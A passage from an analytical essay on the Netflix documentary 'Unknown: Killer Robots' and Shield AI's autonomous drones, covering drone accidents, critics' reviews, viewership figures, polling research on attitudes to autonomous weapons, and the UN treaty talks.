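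Cheap aircraft do help a defender. Tseng says a Predator or Reaper costs about $40 million and a V-BAT about $1 million, and an invader that might destroy a few airfields in one night cannot destroy a hundred thousand small aircraft. But nobody can test the claim about Ukraine, and it doesn't account for the drones Russia could have bought for the same money.

Tseng expects every modern military to announce a million-drone force within five years. He also said that if China announced a force of 100 million, it would terrify the United States. A frightened government may hold back, but it may also build more drones or strike before the other side is ready. To be credible, the deterrent must also work under jamming, so it would have to rely on limits set in advance, or at least on targets chosen before the communications link fails.

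### Accidents, Ukraine and Gaza

In April 2024, the propeller of Shield AI's V-BAT drone partly severed three fingers of a US Navy sailor who was helping it land. DroneXL (2026) reports that the company then added new landing gear and warning stickers, and changed the drone so that it no longer needed a person's help to take off or land. According to Fortune, the accident hurt Shield AI's revenue that year. Ryan Tseng later called the V-BAT "a radically better airplane".

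On 12 May 2026, another V-BAT propeller cut off two of a Romanian Navy official's fingers and broke a third during training on a boat off Texas. Jeans made the accident public in June in *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation. The UK Defence Journal reported that the investigation drew on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors.

The propeller injury weakens Brandon Tseng's assurance to Safian that the company builds well-engineered systems that do what people want, because somebody was hurt again after the company had announced a remedy for this danger. The injury is not evidence of whether Hivemind can recognise a target.

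Brandon Tseng told members of Congress in September 2024 that Ukraine had "been a great laboratory", because Ukrainians refuse to use anything that fails in battle. MacColl cites a Wall Street Journal report that almost all drones from American startups had failed there under electronic warfare. Tseng said Shield AI's had done better because they can fly without GPS, but he would not tell her how many the company had sent.

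Safian also brought up Gaza, where Israeli forces had used the company's technology, and asked whether this was the impact Tseng had been aiming for. Tseng talked about what he had read on autonomy before 2015 and did not mention Gaza. Later Safian asked to what extent the company monitors whether customers use its products for a just mission. Tseng answered that customers may keep what happens on a mission to themselves, that the State Department governs exports, and that he had never had a serious disagreement with the department.

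About two-thirds of Shield AI's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Pentagon's own organisations, so a foreign army that buys Hivemind follows its own rules on who must approve an attack.

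## What the coverage did to public debate

Critics mostly liked *Unknown: Killer Robots*, but they disagreed about whose side it was on. The review site Rotten Tomatoes lists nine critics' reviews and rates them all as favourable, including one that gave the film two and a half stars out of five and called it "cold and distant". Ordinary viewers liked it less, with 69% approving.

Lucy Mangan gave the film four stars in the Guardian. She thought it sympathised with the people "making all the cool stuff", a verdict that gave Broadcast's round-up of reviews for the British television trade its title, *You sense that its heart lies with the cool guys*. She doesn't seem to have meant this as a serious complaint, because she also found it hard not to be mesmerised by the machines. John Serba of the website Decider thought the film had a level-headed tone despite its title, and credited the director,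 Jesse Sweet, with avoiding wild speculation.

Anita Singh of the Telegraph wrote that the film made the future it showed "feel dully inevitable", which she thought was worse than the chilling effect she had expected. Hugo Rifkind of the Times was pleasantly surprised by how easy it all was to grasp, but this also frightened him. Serba also thought that the race for a stronger military would probably outpace any effort to use AI safely.

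This sense of inevitability probably matters more than how much time the film gave each side. Tseng argues that rivals will build these machines whatever the United States does. A viewer who leaves thinking that nobody can stop the machines from being built has accepted much of that argument, even if he found Emilia Javorsky, the film's main critic of autonomous weapons, more persuasive on everything else.

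Serba sympathized with Tseng himself. He thought nobody could deny the emotion behind Tseng's wish to protect other soldiers, and he wanted someone to put Tseng and Javorsky in the same room. The magazine India's World, in a later piece on the film, also contrasted the two. Laurie Calhoun's essay for the Libertarian Institute was much more hostile to the case for the machines.

### How many people watched

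Netflix's *Top 10 Week of July 10* gives the film 2.7 million views in its first week and ranks it tenth among English-language films. *The Out-Laws*, a bank-heist comedy, had 28.6 million. Two other films in the same series also had more views in their first weeks. Netflix's *Top 10 Week of July 3* gives 5.6 million for *The Lost Pyramid*, and its *Top 10 Week of July 17* gives 6.5 million for *Cave of Bones*. All three came out on a Monday, so their first weeks are comparable.

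Netflix calculates a film's views by dividing the total hours watched, which the Manila Bulletin lists as 3.2 million for this film, by the film's length. Two people who each watch half the film therefore count as one view, as does a family of four watching together. Durand (2023), in *Netflix Top 10 Report*, warns that a figure calculated this way does not measure the audience.

The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so if every view in the first week had been a different American adult, the audience would have been about 1% of them. A typical national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not have detected the effect even if all of those viewers had changed their minds. The film has stayed on Netflix and more people must have watched it, but that audience built up slowly, which makes its effect even harder to separate from that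 of everything else people heard about AI.

### Who used the film

The clearest example of the film being used in public debate is Fox Business' *Former Navy SEAL, Netflix star says AI is deterrent to war*. The article introduces Tseng as the star of the documentary and quotes nobody else. He compared military AI to nuclear weapons, which he credited with some 70 years of relative stability. The article is undated, but it links to live coverage of a congressional hearing on 18 July 2023, so it probably appeared about a week after the film.

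Tseng said that "thousands of aircraft" over the border between Russia and Ukraine would have made Putin think again about invading. He later spoke of hundreds of thousands in his 2026 podcast interview, and he did not explain either number.

Viewers of the Netflix film heard from Tseng's critics within the hour, but the Fox Business article presented him as a Netflix star and left the critics out. In *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, objected that a New York Times essay promoted AI weapons while ignoring the risks. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchoff, who wrote the essay, had helped build the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that gave Shield AI its first contract, and Shah now runs a firm that invests in defence startups. Hartung also argued that any attempt to limit AI weapons fails once people accept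 a race with China as the overriding reason for building them. His complaint about ignoring the risks fits the Fox Business interview much better than the film.

The other side also used the film. Five days before the release, the Future of Life Institute recommended it and linked to the trailer in *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023), an issue of its newsletter, which had more than 28,000 subscribers. Javorsky works for the institute, so this was partly publicity for a colleague. The next issue, *Hollywood Talks AI*, grouped the film with *Oppenheimer* and the latest *Mission: Impossible* as signs that the institute's causes were reaching the screen. It quoted a reviewer's warning that the future of AI "will fill you with unholy terror".

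Those words come from the headline of Mangan's review. Subscribers would hardly have guessed from them that Mangan also thought the film favored the people building the machines.

Some uses of the film were more neutral. The Center for a New American Security listed it among its publications on 21 July because three of the center's experts appear in it. Common Sense Media, which advises parents, rated it suitable from age 11 and suggested questions for families to discuss, including whether there should be a worldwide ban on machines deciding to strike human beings and whether Sean Ekins's team was right to publish its work on toxic molecules. Nobody knows how many families discussed these questions.

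Campaigners also had their own films, in which they could choose the speakers and the message. The Future of Life Institute (2021) used interviews to promote a sequel to *Slaughterbots*, its short drama about swarms of tiny killer drones. In the interviews, Javorsky explained the policy goals and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for a ban. According to Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots released *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary about letting machines make life-and-death decisions, in 2022. The campaign does not appear to have used the Netflix film.

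Shield AI reuses press coverage on its own website. It posted a notice of the 2020 WIRED profile, calling the author "acclaimed", and in 2024 it republished MacColl's TechCrunch interview, whose headline refers to the AI weapon "no one wants". Shield AI's *What We've Been Up To* lists an interview on Defense One's podcast and a place on Time magazine's list of people in AI alongside news of drone sales to the Dutch navy. This is common practice and not dishonest, but people who read about Shield AI on its website are reading articles that the company picked.

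### Lawmakers

The congressional hearing on battlefield AI took place on 18 July, eight days after the film's release. The committee had almost certainly planned it before the film came out, because House committees normally have to announce a hearing at least a week ahead. One witness was Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued in *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023) that AI is vital to national security.

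Tseng advised senators later that year at a forum on AI and national security hosted by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. In his written statement, Tseng asked for stable funding, changes to how the Pentagon awards contracts and "appropriate regulatory waivers" for AI used in national security. He also asked the senators to help the public "validate and trust new technologies".

That last request shows that Tseng considered public trust worth raising with lawmakers, but not that he was invited because of the Netflix film. Schumer had announced the forums in June, before the film came out, and the president of a defence company worth billions was an obvious guest. No member of Congress or UN delegate appears to have cited the film in these debates.

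### Do these arguments change minds?

Most people were against autonomous weapons long before the film. Political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans that 55% opposed them and 26% were in favour. The polling company Ipsos found 56% opposed across 23 countries in January 2017, and 61% across 26 countries in December 2018. Two-thirds of the opponents in the second poll said the weapons would cross a moral line.

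Polls like these give respondents no reason to want the weapons. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, ran two survey experiments with Americans to test what happens when people hear a reason, and reported them in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). In such experiments, researchers randomly give people different versions of a text and compare their answers, so any difference beyond chance must come from the text.

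Horowitz found that people became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. These reasons are close to Tseng's two main arguments in the film, about rivals and soldiers' lives.

Tseng's third argument is that better information leads to better decisions. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested a similar idea on a large sample of Americans in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024). Attitudes to autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether people thought they made more or fewer mistakes than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that worries about human dignity increased opposition. If that is right, Izumi Nakamitsu's doubt about whether machines can recognise civilians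 may persuade more Americans than her moral objection.

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, found that Americans who had watched a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films before asking the questions strengthened the pattern among those who watched a lot of them. The link between viewing and opposition doesn't prove that the films caused the opposition, because people who already distrust machines may be drawn to such films. The reminder is better evidence that films affect opinion, since the researchers controlled who got it.

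*Unknown: Killer Robots* includes clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which should push some viewers to oppose autonomous weapons, and a former SEAL who lost colleagues, whose story should push others to support them. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. They also measure opinion within minutes, when people still remember exactly what they have read, while a viewer might give an opinion months after seeing the film, or never. And Netflix viewers choose what to watch, so they probably already differ from the average survey respondent.

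Tseng's most moving example concerns Nova, an unarmed drone, whereas Horowitz's experiments were about machines that attack. A viewer who likes the idea of a drone searching a house may or may not feel the same way about an armed one.

The nearest comparison for a longer message that presents both sides is a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI research threatens humanity's existence. Max Tegmark, who is also in the film, spoke for the motion. According to the Future of Life Institute, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and 64% afterwards. The voting app failed, so the organisers collected the final votes by email over the next day, and the three-point change may mean nothing. A film that presents both sides could plausibly have a similarly small effect on average, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

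Nobody seems to have properly tested whether *Killer Robots* changed viewers' opinions about autonomous weapons. That would mean randomly assigning people to watch either this film or another in the series, such as *The Lost Pyramid*, and asking them about autonomous weapons a month later.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016. Decisions require consensus, so one government can block an agreement that nearly all the others want.

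In November 2018 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a ban on machines with the power to take human lives, describing them as "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Nakamitsu, who works for him, uses the same words in the Netflix film, so here the UN clearly influenced the film rather than the reverse.

On 18 July 2023, eight days after the film came out, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should negotiate a legally binding agreement by 2026. He repeated the call that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. By then, more than 70 countries wanted new international law. Guterres had been asking for a ban for almost five years, so the film isn't needed to explain these events.

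The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, moved faster than the treaty talks. On 2 December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against. The vote indicated support for regulation, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

Campaigners kept working on the treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) has a chapter on a legally binding instrument immediately after the group's mission and values.

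The group of experts had a mandate to work out elements of an agreement by consensus, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia had long opposed a new ban, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start developing international rules, too late to finish the agreement Guterres had wanted by the end of the year.
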